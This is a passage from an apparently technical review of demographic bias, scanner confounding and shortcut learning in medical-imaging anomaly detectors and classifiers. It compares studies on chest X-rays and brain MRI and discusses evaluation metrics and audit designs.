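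The ratio was below 1.2 for more than 70% of the groups. A few groups had much higher ratios, though usually with only one combination of detector and collection. An autoencoder trained on CelebA flagged people with beards at more than three times the rate of others. A detector that scores each image by its distance from a single central point had a ratio of 1.27 on the same photographs, and the autoencoder's ratio was 1.06 on the other collection.

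Livanos and Davidson proposed four causes. The X-ray experiment bears on them to different degrees.

| Proposed cause | Meaning | Support from the X-ray experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Incompressibility | The network rebuilds the group's images less accurately | Fits the gaps that remained at equal shares, but Meissen and colleagues did not test it directly |
| Under-representation | The group is a small part of the archive | Strong, because results changed when only the share changed |
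| Spurious features | The group varies in ways that don't matter, such as hats | None; Meissen and colleagues excluded X-rays with support devices, which removed one candidate |
| Noisy group labels | The tag is wrong for many people | None; Meissen and colleagues could not find out how the archives had recorded sex and race |

In the face study, unfairness correlated most strongly with incompressibility and least with under-representation. This seems to contradict the X-ray results, but the two studies measured different things. Meissen and colleagues varied only the share, so even a modest effect could produce a correlation near 1, because correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is. Livanos and Davidson compared groups that differ in many ways at once, which made the effect of size harder to see. Their measure of under-representation also reflects how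 lopsided a split is, but not whether the rarer side is the one the detector flags.

The result for incompressibility is less informative than it looks, because an autoencoder almost by definition flags the groups whose images it rebuilds badly. The result doesn't explain why some healthy people's images are harder to rebuild than others. Photographs of faces also have no correct label of normal or abnormal, so the ratios compare how often the detectors flagged each group and can't separate false alarms from correct ones.

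### When the share makes no difference

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, used nearly the same design as Meissen and colleagues, but with classifiers. They gave a network some initial training, then trained it further on datasets of a fixed size, varying a group's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. In MIMIC-CXR, a classifier for fluid around the lungs was equally accurate for older patients whether they made up none or all of the further training data. But in a collection of skin images, a classifier was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training included none of them.

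The usual explanations did not predict which groups would be affected by a change in their share. Some groups that were scarce in the initial training data gained nothing from a larger share later. Alloula and colleagues argue that the share matters when the network already represents two groups very differently, because what it learns from one then carries over poorly to the other. Their results fit this explanation, and developers can measure how differently the network represents the groups before collecting more data.

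The difference in tasks probably explains part of why age mattered for the detectors trained on the same Boston archive. A classifier can rely on the signs of fluid, which may look alike at 25 and 75, whereas an anomaly detector has to learn the whole appearance of a healthy chest. The slopes that Meissen and colleagues measured for detectors should therefore not be applied to classifiers, nor should classifier results be applied to detectors.

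Studies that only observe an existing mix are weaker evidence. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a classifier did best on people aged 40 to 64 in three archives and worse on younger and older groups, which were under-represented. The result fits the idea that a group's share affects its scores, but the researchers did not vary the share, and disease may be easier to recognise in middle age.

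### Sick people whom a model calls healthy

False alarms are only half of the problem. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, studied the opposite error with classifiers trained on the same three archives, and on a combination of all three with 707,626 images. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of people with a recorded disease for whom the classifier predicted "no finding". (They call this a false positive rate, because "no finding" is the label that the model predicts. It has nothing to do with false alarms.)

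On MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. CheXpert and the combined archive also had higher rates for women and younger people. On ChestX-ray14, the rate was instead highest for men and for people over 80, although few patients were that old. The hospital where its X-rays were taken admits only people with an illness that its institutes are studying, so referral may explain part of the difference.

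Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also checked how often the models wrongly reported disease in healthy people. This generally happened less often in the groups with more missed disease, so the models were not simply making more errors of every kind in those groups. The researchers concluded that the models selectively underdiagnosed these patients.

Together with the results of Meissen and colleagues, this finding suggests that the direction of an error is hard to predict from the archive alone. On MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the anomaly detectors gave healthy women unusually high scores, while the classifiers called sick women healthy unusually often. This may be because a classifier can learn how common disease is in each group, whereas an anomaly detector never trains on images of disease.

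### The dispute over disease rates and labels

Two critical letters followed in 2022. In *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues argued that researchers must account for other differences between groups before attributing a gap to race or sex. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker raised more specific objections in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*.

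Disease rates differ between the groups. In CheXpert, 7% of X-rays of White women over 40 and 9% of X-rays of Black women over 40 carry the label "no finding". Among women under 40, the figures are 15% and 21%. A classifier can learn that young women are more often healthy and give them higher scores for "no finding". With one threshold for everybody, it will then call more sick young women healthy and fewer healthy young women sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this pattern as a sign of selective underdiagnosis. The pattern is evidence against random error, but it could come from either biased diagnosis or a difference in disease rates.

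Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each archive at random, so any bias in the training labels is also in the test labels. Suppose doctors overlooked disease in 20 of 100 sick people from one group. A classifier that repeated the doctors' mistakes would score perfectly, while one that recognised all 100 would appear to make 20 errors. This is a serious weakness in the test, but it does not explain the reported gaps. The 20 apparent errors would count as healthy people wrongly called sick, and the underserved groups had fewer of those. Biased labels are more likely to have hidden some of the classifier's missed diagnoses than to have made it appear to miss disease that wasn't there.

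Bernhardt and colleagues also point out that the labels are noisy. The software that read the CheXpert reports had an F1 score of 0.76 for "no finding" when compared with radiologists' labels. This score combines the share of true cases the software finds with the share of its "no finding" labels that are right, and 1 is perfect. Some of the combined groups were also small. MIMIC-CXR records race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, which removes about 100,000 X-rays from those comparisons.

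*Nature Medicine* published a reply to both letters in the same year. The original paper already contained an answer on disease rates, which was that more frequent underdiagnosis harms a group even if the cause is a lower rate of disease. That answer is useful to a hospital deciding whether to use the classifier, but less useful to a builder trying to repair one. According to Bernhardt and colleagues, a builder can correct for differing disease rates by adjusting the data or the thresholds, but wrong labels may require experts to label the images again.

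### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* extends the finding to a newer kind of model, trained on both images and text. On MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points. Groups whose disease was missed more often again had fewer healthy people wrongly called sick. Because the study used the same measure on one of the same archives, the objections to the earlier work apply to it too.

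*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that radiologists who labelled CheXpert images disagreed about equally often in every group, with a somewhat larger difference by age. It concludes that label noise probably contributes little to the gaps. The finding makes random mistakes a less likely cause, but it doesn't rule out shared ones, because radiologists who all overlook the same sign in the same group would still agree with one another.

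Biased labels can do great damage. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) introduced wrong breast-density labels into mammograms from some makes of scanner. When the majority group had the biased labels, its true positive rate was 0.898 with a threshold chosen on correctly labelled images and 0.518 with one chosen on images with biased labels. The training labels were biased in both cases, so using a modest set of trustworthy labels to choose the threshold made a large difference.

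The effect also depends on whether a network can tell the groups apart. If so, it can learn a separate rule for each, including a different standard for what counts as healthy. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tested how well a person's group could be recognised from an image, using eleven combinations of medical archive and patient characteristic. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.99.

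The study by Lotfinia and colleagues is the closest recent test of the racial gaps. Its main chest X-ray results come from 117 classifiers, each for one finding. It compares race groups within each hospital to rule out the effect of differences between hospitals. The false-alarm rate differed significantly between race groups in 107 classifiers in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The typical gap was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding in Boston and 6 at Stanford. Neither AUROC nor sensitivity differed significantly by race in any classifier at either hospital. Initial training on racially balanced X-rays did not change the overall result.

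This weakens the case that such models miss more disease in some racial groups, but does not settle it. Lotfinia and colleagues warn that a non-significant difference is not evidence of equality, and in Boston a gap in AUROC typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be detected. They also tested single findings rather than the label "no finding", and their labels for these two hospitals come from the archives that the critics distrust.

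The same doubt applies to the anomaly detectors, because Meissen and colleagues built their baselines from X-rays labelled "no finding". If doctors overlooked disease more often in one group, that group's part of the baseline would include more diseased X-rays. The detector would then give the group lower anomaly scores, which means fewer false alarms, a better subgroup AUROC and more missed disease.

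An auditor can check whether disease was overlooked more often in one group by having radiologists read a random sample of "normal" X-rays from each group without seeing the original reports or the patients' details. If they read 200 from each group and found disease in 4% of one sample and 10% of the other, the difference would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

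## Testing on healthy people from other scanners, sites and ages

In the chest X-ray experiments, the healthy and sick test images came from the same hospitals. Tests of brain-scan detectors often can't do this, because few public collections hold scans of both healthy and sick people. Researchers tend to take the healthy scans from a volunteer study and the sick ones from a hospital collection, so the two sets may also differ in scanner, age and sex. Any of these differences can raise the anomaly score, so a detector can appear to detect disease when it is responding to a change of scanner.

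### When the source passes for the disease

This also happens outside brain imaging. Researchers have often tested whether detectors can find polyps (small growths on the gut wall) in Hyper-Kvasir, a public collection of videos from inside the gut. Meissen, in *Domain Shift as a Confounding Variable in Unsupervised Pathology Detection*, points out that a doctor who sees nothing unusual keeps the camera moving, but inspects a polyp closely, which changes the angle and the lighting. The detectors were mostly responding to that change. Bercea, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI*, add that such detectors still scored very well after researchers had removed the polyps from the maps of differences.

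Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021), in *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, measured the same effect in brain scans. They trained an autoencoder on scans of 653 healthy people from one study and tested it on a collection of tumour scans from other machines. The detector separated slices showing a tumour from healthy slices from the training study with an AUROC of 0.92. But it also separated the tumour patients' tumour-free slices from those healthy slices with an AUROC of 0.84. When the comparison group included tumour-free slices from both sources, the AUROC for finding tumours fell to 0.72.

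The tumour-free slices are an imperfect control, because a tumour can push the rest of the brain out of shape. Some of the 0.84 may therefore reflect disease. The drop from 0.92 to 0.72 is still large, and two attempts to correct for the source did little. Matching the brightness of all scans to one reference scan hardly changed the results. Heer and colleagues also tried a score based on how widely the differences spread across the image, since a new scanner should alter the whole picture and a lesion only part of it. This score detected tumours less well than the ordinary one, with an AUROC of 0.65.

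### Men who seemed easy to diagnose

Bercea and colleagues designed their study to separate the two effects. They used ADNI, the North American dementia study, which scanned healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease on the same machines. They trained an autoencoder on 434 scans of healthy white women, all from Siemens scanners, then tested it on groups that differed in scanner make, sex or race.

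They scored each group in two ways. In the mismatched comparison, they compared the group's patients with healthy white women scanned on Siemens machines, as many published tests in effect do. In the matched comparison, they compared the patients with healthy people from the same group.

| Patients with Alzheimer's disease | AUROC, mismatched | AUROC, matched |
|---|---|---|
| White women, Siemens | 0.646 | 0.646 |
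| White men, Siemens | 0.867 | 0.617 |
| White women, Philips | 0.503 | 0.547 |
| White women, GE | 0.602 | 0.646 |
| Black women, Siemens | 0.555 | 0.564 |
| Asian women, Siemens | 0.651 | 0.736 |

The detector was trained without scans of men, and the matched comparison shows that it gave high scores to healthy men as well as to men with Alzheimer's disease. It was mostly telling men from women, which is why it seems excellent at finding the disease in men in the mismatched comparison.

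The two figures for men also let us estimate how abnormal this detector rated healthy men. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a healthy man scored higher than a healthy woman in about 79% of pairs. A woman with Alzheimer's disease scored higher than a healthy woman in only 65%. On the same assumption, a clinic that set its threshold to flag 10% of healthy women would flag about 45% of healthy men and only 23% of women with the disease.

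A mismatch can also hide disease. The scores of patients scanned on Philips machines were indistinguishable from those of healthy women scanned on Siemens machines (AUROC 0.503). By the same kind of estimate, healthy women scored slightly lower on Philips scanners than on Siemens ones, which cancelled out the small rise caused by the disease. A hospital that watches only for false alarms could therefore miss a scanner mismatch.

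The study is weaker evidence about what causes the gaps. Bercea and colleagues did not train a second detector on men or on a mixed group, so we can't tell how much a better archive would have lowered the men's scores. Men still scored higher than women of similar age and brain volume, and the researchers could not identify the cause. The scanner groups also contained different people. With so few scans, the matched gap of 0.10 between Siemens and Philips is just within the range that chance could produce.

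### How the share of patients changes the precision-recall area

Bercea and colleagues also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, where the gaps look far worse. *Recall* is the share of sick people whom the detector flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged people who are sick. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves, and the area under it is roughly the average precision. In the matched comparisons, this area was 0.65 for the white women scanned on Siemens machines, 0.38 for men and 0.15 for Black women.

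Precision depends on how many sick people are in the test. If π is their share, then

precision = π · recall / (π · recall + (1 − π) · false-alarm rate)

A detector that flags 60% of sick people and 40% of healthy ones has a precision of 62% when 52% of the people tested are sick, but only 18% when 13% are sick. Its precision falls even though it still flags sick and healthy people at the same rates. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* explains that the area under the precision-recall curve also depends on the share of sick people, and equals that share for a detector that guesses.

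The test sets in the Alzheimer's study had very different shares of patients. The last column below gives the expected area if only that share changed and the detector worked equally well in every group, with an AUROC of 0.646 and scores that follow bell curves of equal width.

| Group | Healthy scans | Patients' scans | Patients' share | Reported area | Expected area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women, Siemens | 122 | 131 | 52% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
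| White men, Siemens | 480 | 188 | 28% | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| White women, Philips | 171 | 73 | 30% | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| White women, GE | 70 | 36 | 34% | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Black women, Siemens | 103 | 16 | 13% | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Asian women, Siemens | 18 | 8 | 31% | 0.68 | 0.44 |

For men, the area fell by 0.26, and the smaller share of patients accounts for about 0.24 of that. For Black women, it fell by 0.50, and the smaller share accounts for about 0.43. On GE scanners, the reported area is well above what the share of patients would predict, though slightly lower than for the first group.

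The remaining result for Black women is hard to interpret because it rests on only 16 scans of patients. The 95% confidence interval around their AUROC of 0.564 runs from about 0.41 to 0.72. That range includes 0.5, which would mean the detector did no better than chance, and 0.646, which would mean it worked as well as it did for white women. The study therefore can't show either that the detector fails Black women or that it works for them.

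### Which measure to trust

Bercea and colleagues interpret these figures differently, arguing that AUROC is too optimistic when the numbers of healthy and sick people are very unequal, and that the precision-recall area is more robust. One of their examples is the mismatched comparison for Asian women, where AUROC was the same as for the first group (0.65) but the precision-recall area was only 0.10. That comparison included 8 patients and 122 healthy women. With patients making up only 6% of the total, a detector that worked as well as it did on the first group would have a precision-recall area of about 0.11. The small share of patients therefore explains the low area, which isn't evidence that AUROC missed a drop in performance.

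Two studies from 2024 reject the common belief that precision-recall is better than AUROC when the numbers of positive and negative cases are unequal. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated classifiers of fixed skill and changed only the share of positive cases, from 50% to 1%. AUROC stayed the same, but the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. Subtracting the share of positive cases from that area, or dividing the area by the share, did not remove the effect, because its size depends on how good the classifier is.

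*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with comparing groups. When a model ranks a healthy person just above a sick one, correcting their order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) more near the top. If a disease is much more common in one group, that group fills the top of the ranking, so correcting errors there improves AUPRC the most.

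In one simulation, McDermott and colleagues gave two groups disease rates of 5% and 1%, then repeatedly tried random changes to the scores and kept the best. Choosing the best by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, but choosing by the precision-recall area improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. Results from four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar rates and supported the theory where the rates were further apart. A builder who uses the precision-recall area to choose between detectors may therefore pick one that works poorly for groups in which disease is rare.

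Precision still matters to a clinic because it is the share of alarms that are real. But it is a mistake to compare precision between test sets with different shares of sick people. One remedy is to recalculate every result at the same share. *CoCoScore*, a study of software that searches scientific texts for related terms, did this by setting the share of positive cases to 10% for all its datasets. For a detector, the sensible figure is the share of sick people expected in the clinic that will use it.

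### One threshold, several healthy populations

In their benchmark of December 2025, Frotscher and colleagues tested on a much larger scale how one fixed threshold treats different healthy populations. They trained detectors on 2,976 scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89, from six scanners. These were T1 scans, one of the standard types of MRI image, and the researchers repeated the training on a similar number of the T2 type. (Their text mentions six methods, but the results cover eight.)

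They set each detector's threshold on 92 separate scans of people with tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis or white matter hyperintensities, which are bright spots that become more common with age. For each detector, they chose the threshold whose flagged areas overlapped most closely with the lesions experts had outlined. They then applied the same threshold to three sets of healthy people. Their false positive rate is the share of healthy *voxels*, the small cubes that make up a scan, that the detector flags, not the share of healthy people flagged.

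| Detector | 139 people, older 1.5-tesla scanners | 105 people, 3-tesla scanners | 92 people, a scanner type used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disyre | 0.08% | 0.20% | 0.04% |
| ANDi | 0.48% | 0.58% | 0.38% |
| PatchCore | 1.84% | 0.47% | 0.03% |
| IterMask | 16.0% | 14.2% | 1.7% |

PatchCore, the memory-bank method, flagged more than 50 times as much healthy tissue in the first set as in the last. A hospital that tested it only on the familiar scanner type would miss this problem. PatchCore also beats Disyre on the familiar scanners but does far worse than Disyre on the older ones. Frotscher and colleagues blame lower image quality and the small number of 1.5-tesla scans in training, but the three sets also contain different people, so age or sex could explain part of the difference.

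The analysis of age and sex used 725 healthy people from a study of ageing. With every detector, the share of healthy tissue flagged rose with age and was higher in men than in women. The rate in men was 1.1 to 1.9 times the rate in women, depending on the detector and the type of image.

The archive Frotscher and colleagues used contained both sexes, and men's brains still looked more abnormal. So although training only on women may have widened the gap that Bercea and colleagues found in the earlier Alzheimer's study, it is probably not the whole cause. The chest X-ray detectors' scores also differed between men and women, even with equal shares of each in the training data.

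Frotscher and colleagues observe that the most accurate detectors were among the least biased, but this depends on whether bias is measured as a difference or a ratio. Disyre, the best detector overall, flagged very little healthy tissue in either sex, so the absolute difference between men and women was tiny. Its rate in men was still about 1.4 times its rate in women on one image type and 1.6 times on the other. RIAD, one of the weakest detectors, had a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.2 because it flagged a great deal of healthy tissue in both sexes.

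Some of the "false" alarms behind the rise with age may be correct detections of something harmless. Frotscher and colleagues counted everything a detector flagged in the healthy volunteers as a false alarm, reasoning that lesions are extremely rare in the general population. But white matter hyperintensities are common in older people who feel well, and the researchers had chosen the thresholds partly to find them. Behrendt and colleagues note in their review that such spots may count as normal ageing in an older person, while similar-looking spots from small strokes do not. Whether these detections count as errors depends on how the builder defined normal.

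### Ninety-two scans instead of three thousand

Frotscher and colleagues also trained the detectors on only 3% of the T1 scans, from 92 people. Most detectors outlined lesions almost as well as before and flagged about as much healthy tissue. The researchers conclude that the design of these detectors limits them more than a shortage of data does.

Only four detectors were shown to be stable when the archive shrank. RIAD was left out because its training was unstable. PatchCore's result doesn't show the effect of having more data, because it had used only 92 scans in the main experiment too, since a larger memory bank would have taken too long to build. Of the remaining six detectors, UniAD flagged a different amount of healthy tissue and outlined lesions differently, and IterMask's false alarms also changed.

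The experiment changed the number of scans but did not deliberately change the mix of people, so the result doesn't show that the archive hardly matters. At least 58% of the full archive came from two studies, one of children and adolescents and one of young adults, and a random 3% of the archive would have a similar skew. As in the example with two groups, archives of different sizes but with the same skew should produce similar baselines.

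The researchers also checked the smaller training set only on the familiar scanner type and on the scans they had used to set the thresholds. They did not repeat the tests on older scanners or in the study of ageing, where a shortage of similar training scans would matter most. The experiment therefore gives a builder good reason not to collect another thousand scans of young volunteers, but no reason to skip collecting a hundred scans of people over 75. Someone could test whether those would help by training one detector on 92 young people and another on 92 people spread evenly across all ages, then comparing the detectors' false alarms in healthy older people.

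### A test that separates disease from source

The best starting point is everyone doctors suspected of having the disease at each hospital over a fixed period. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* warns against picking controls from routine records just because they tested negative, since doctors may have ordered the test for a different reason. Starting from suspected patients also keeps the difficult cases, which guards against the spectrum bias that Pavlou and colleagues describe.

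For a detector meant for a memory clinic with two makes of scanner, the test could run as follows:

1. The builder sorts the suspected patients by scanner make, sex and age band, and keeps those whose diagnosis later tests confirmed or ruled out.
2. Within each group, the builder matches people with and without the disease by age, and checks that the disease is about equally advanced in every group.
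3. On separate scans of people without the disease, the builder chooses a threshold that flags 5% of them, and writes it down before anyone scores the test scans.
4. The builder compares the scores of people without the disease between groups. An AUROC far from 0.5 means that the scanner, or something else about the group, is moving the scores.
5. The builder applies the threshold unchanged and reports, for each group, the false-alarm rate, the share of sick people flagged, the AUROC and the number of people.

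Comparisons between scanners need to account for how advanced the disease is, because large lesions are easier to find. In the benchmark by Frotscher and colleagues, Disyre's overlap with the experts' outlines of stroke damage was 0.43 on scanners used in training, 0.38 on other known scanners and 0.19 on scans from unidentified scanners (1 would be a perfect match). The scans in the last group mostly showed small areas of damage, so the low score may not be due to the scanners alone. When the researchers compared scans with similar amounts of damage, Disyre and ANDi still did clearly worse on unfamiliar scanners if the damage was large, but the difference mostly shrank if it was small.

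Choosing the threshold on people without the disease reduces performance. In their review, Behrendt and colleagues describe a study in which the overlap was 69.3% with a threshold tuned on sick people's scans and 58.7% with one taken from healthy scans. But tuning on sick people's scans requires the builder to know which disease to expect, which defeats much of the purpose of an anomaly detector. A clinic that looks for one known disease can reasonably tune its threshold on sick people, as long as none of them are in the test. If it plans to use a separate threshold for each scanner, it should fix them all before the test.

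The comparison in step 4 needs no sick people, so a builder can run it first and with little effort. In the Alzheimer's study, it would have revealed the problem with men immediately. Scanning the same few volunteers on both machines would strengthen the comparison, because any difference would then come from the machines.

Matched groups don't have the clinic's mix of sick and healthy people, so the builder has to calculate precision separately. If the detector flags 70% of sick people and 5% of healthy people, 86% of its alarms will be correct in a clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, but only 22% will be correct in a screening programme where 2% have it.

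Measuring a false-alarm rate of 5% to within 3 percentage points takes about 200 people without the disease. Measuring a detection rate of 70% to within 10 points takes about 80 people with the disease. With only 16, as in the group of Black women, the margin is 22 points either way. The builder can still report that group's false-alarm rate, but should record its detection rate as unknown until more patients have been scanned.

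## Finding shortcuts and failing groups that nobody recorded

The test for the memory clinic sorts patients by scanner make, sex and age, so it works only if someone recorded all three. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* likewise notes that an auditor of tissue-image models can test a group separately only if metadata (information stored alongside the images) identify its members. Such information is often missing. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States, in which age groups were reported for fewer than 19% of devices and race or ethnicity for fewer than 4%. A model can also fail a group that no form records, such as patients with a collapsed lung that has not yet been treated.

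### How a shortcut creates a hidden group

A model could learn to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) based solely on whether a chest drain is visible. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 X-rays, 1,000 show a pneumothorax. A drain is visible in 80% of those and in 2% of the others, where it was placed for another reason, such as heart surgery.

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 800, flagged correctly | 200, missed |
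| No pneumothorax | 180, flagged wrongly | 8,820, passed correctly |

The model gets 96% of the X-rays right and has an AUROC of 0.89, although it has learned nothing about lungs. For untreated patients its AUROC is 0.49, no better than guessing. It fails on patients who have only the drain or only the disease. Those patients can be of any age or sex, so a breakdown by age and sex might not reveal the failure.

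The real model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined had learned more than this, but it also did worse on patients without a drain, with an AUROC of 0.77 for them and 0.87 overall. Its positive predictions of pneumothorax were correct 90% of the time for patients with a drain and 60% of the time for those without one.

An anomaly detector can have a similar fault. Few X-rays filed as normal show a drain, so a drain is likely to raise the anomaly score. If most of the collapsed lungs in the test have drains, the detector will appear to recognise collapsed lungs.

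### Why an ordinary test does not reveal a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions.

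At least three rules fit the training pictures: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also fit any test pictures drawn from the same source, so a high score can't show which rule the network uses. The same problem arises whenever a builder splits an archive at random into training and test images, however large the archive is. The test must include cases where the rules give different answers, such as a star in a corner where the training pictures had moons, or a pneumothorax without a drain.

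Geirhos and colleagues also point out that a classifier can ignore everything except one feature that separates its labels. A detector that rebuilds the whole image is probably less prone to this, because it has to represent the lung as well as the drain.

Some shortcuts are visible before anyone trains a model. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes an archive of eye photographs pooled from several collections. Every image of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, came from a collection of images 1,024 pixels wide, while the images of the other six categories came from collections of images 512 pixels wide. A rule based only on width gave the right answer for 11,221 of 11,223 images. A builder should first check whether file size, date or source predicts the label, which takes little effort.

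### A model that recognised the hospital

In a well-known case, a pneumonia classifier used the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained the classifier on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the NIH Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. They then tested it on X-rays from both hospitals and from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

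| Test X-rays | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together, ranked only by hospital | 0.861 |

Over 90% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one was therefore enough for an AUROC of 0.861, without using any information about the lungs. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but it did about as well there as it did within either training hospital, so the 0.931 is the misleading figure.

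Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. With equal rates at the two hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 on the combined test and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it was 0.899 on the combined test but 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut inflated the combined result. It probably also made the classifier worse elsewhere, but the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

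A separate network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, made 14 mistakes on 30,450 images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on patients to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have been enough, because the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of about 36 of the 49 regions in a typical NIH image. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards without error. The departments used different makes of scanner, and one make stored its images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

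Testing a model at another hospital can also miss shortcuts. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that relies on a feature of ordinary medical practice may work well everywhere and still be of little use. Hospitals in Indiana treat collapsed lungs with drains too, so a test there might not expose the drain shortcut.

### Whether a model uses what it encodes

If a network can identify the hospital from an image, the image contains that information, but this doesn't prove that a pneumonia classifier uses it. The same uncertainty applies to age, sex and race. To find out what a model encodes, researchers usually freeze it and train a simple predictor to estimate the attribute from the numbers in its last layer before the output.

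Suppose this layer holds just two numbers, u, which rises with the amount of fluid around the lungs, and v, which rises with age. The model could calculate its score in either of two ways:

score = u  or  score = u + 0.5v

A predictor can read age from v equally well in both models. Changing v has no effect on the score in the model that uses u alone, but each additional year of age raises the score in the other model. We therefore can't distinguish the two models by how well age can be predicted, and the same caution applies to predicting race from deviation scores.

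Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, devised a test that changes how much a model encodes and checks whether its fairness changes too. For age, it works as follows:

1. They train a network to predict both a finding and the patient's age from the same internal features.
2. They repeat the training with different settings for the age task. Some settings push the network to encode age more strongly, and others push it to discard age. With 25 settings and five runs of each, this gives 125 models.
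3. They freeze each model and measure the average error, in years, of a simple age predictor trained on its features.
4. They measure how much the share of sick people flagged and the false-alarm rate change with age.
5. They check whether the models that encode age more strongly are also the less fair ones.

They tried this on classifiers for fluid around the lungs, using the NIH archive. They could predict age from an ordinary classifier's features with an average error of 11.9 years. The error was 13.6 years when guessing the average age for everybody, and 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age. The classifier therefore encoded some information about age, although nobody had trained it to.

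They then made two altered versions of the training data by leaving out selected patients.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without fluid | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Gap widened | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Ages matched | About zero | 0.12, not significant |

A negative correlation indicates a shortcut, because a larger age error means the model encodes less about age. Encoding age is, by itself, weak evidence of a shortcut. The best evidence for this comes from models with similar age errors, between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Performance changed by about 1.6% per decade of a patient's life in the models trained on matched ages, and by about 47% per decade in those trained on the widened age gap.

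Brown and colleagues found that classifiers for an enlarged heart used race as a shortcut. The more strongly a model encoded whether a patient was Black or White, the less fair it was, and some of the fairer models were just as accurate as the original. In a skin-disease model, they concluded that an age shortcut was probably not to blame for poorer detection of acne in older people. The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because the correlation for acne was −0.18 and narrowly missed statistical significance, while they counted the −0.22 in their table as a shortcut. Detection may also be poorer because acne is harder to recognise in older people or because their labels are worse.

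The test can show that a shortcut is present, but not how much harm it does. It becomes unreliable if the settings barely change what the model encodes, or if a group is too small for a stable measure of fairness. It also needs an attribute that someone suspected and recorded, so it wouldn't work for chest drains in an archive that doesn't list them.

### Three audits for groups without a label

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of looking for such groups. In the most thorough, experts agree in advance on finer categories within each label and sort the test images into them. They do not relabel the much larger training set.

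A hip-fracture classifier with an AUROC of 0.994 found 98.1% of 643 fractures. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by location and appearance. The classifier had found only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones, which are in the neck of the thigh bone. Subtle fractures were 6% of the total but about a third of the misses.

Fuller labelling also showed that some limb X-rays filed as normal had degenerative joint disease. The archive's "abnormal" label covered 92% of fractures and 85% of metal implants, but only 60% of degenerative joint disease. The classifier's AUROC was only 0.76 for degenerative disease, even though this was the most common of the three findings, so rarity does not explain the low score. Its AUROC was 0.98 for implants, the rarest finding, probably because metal is easy to see.

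Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this case would harm many patients, since worn joints are rarely urgent. They are more concerned that experts can label only the categories they think of. Labeling is also slow, and a new treatment or disease can make the list of categories out of date.

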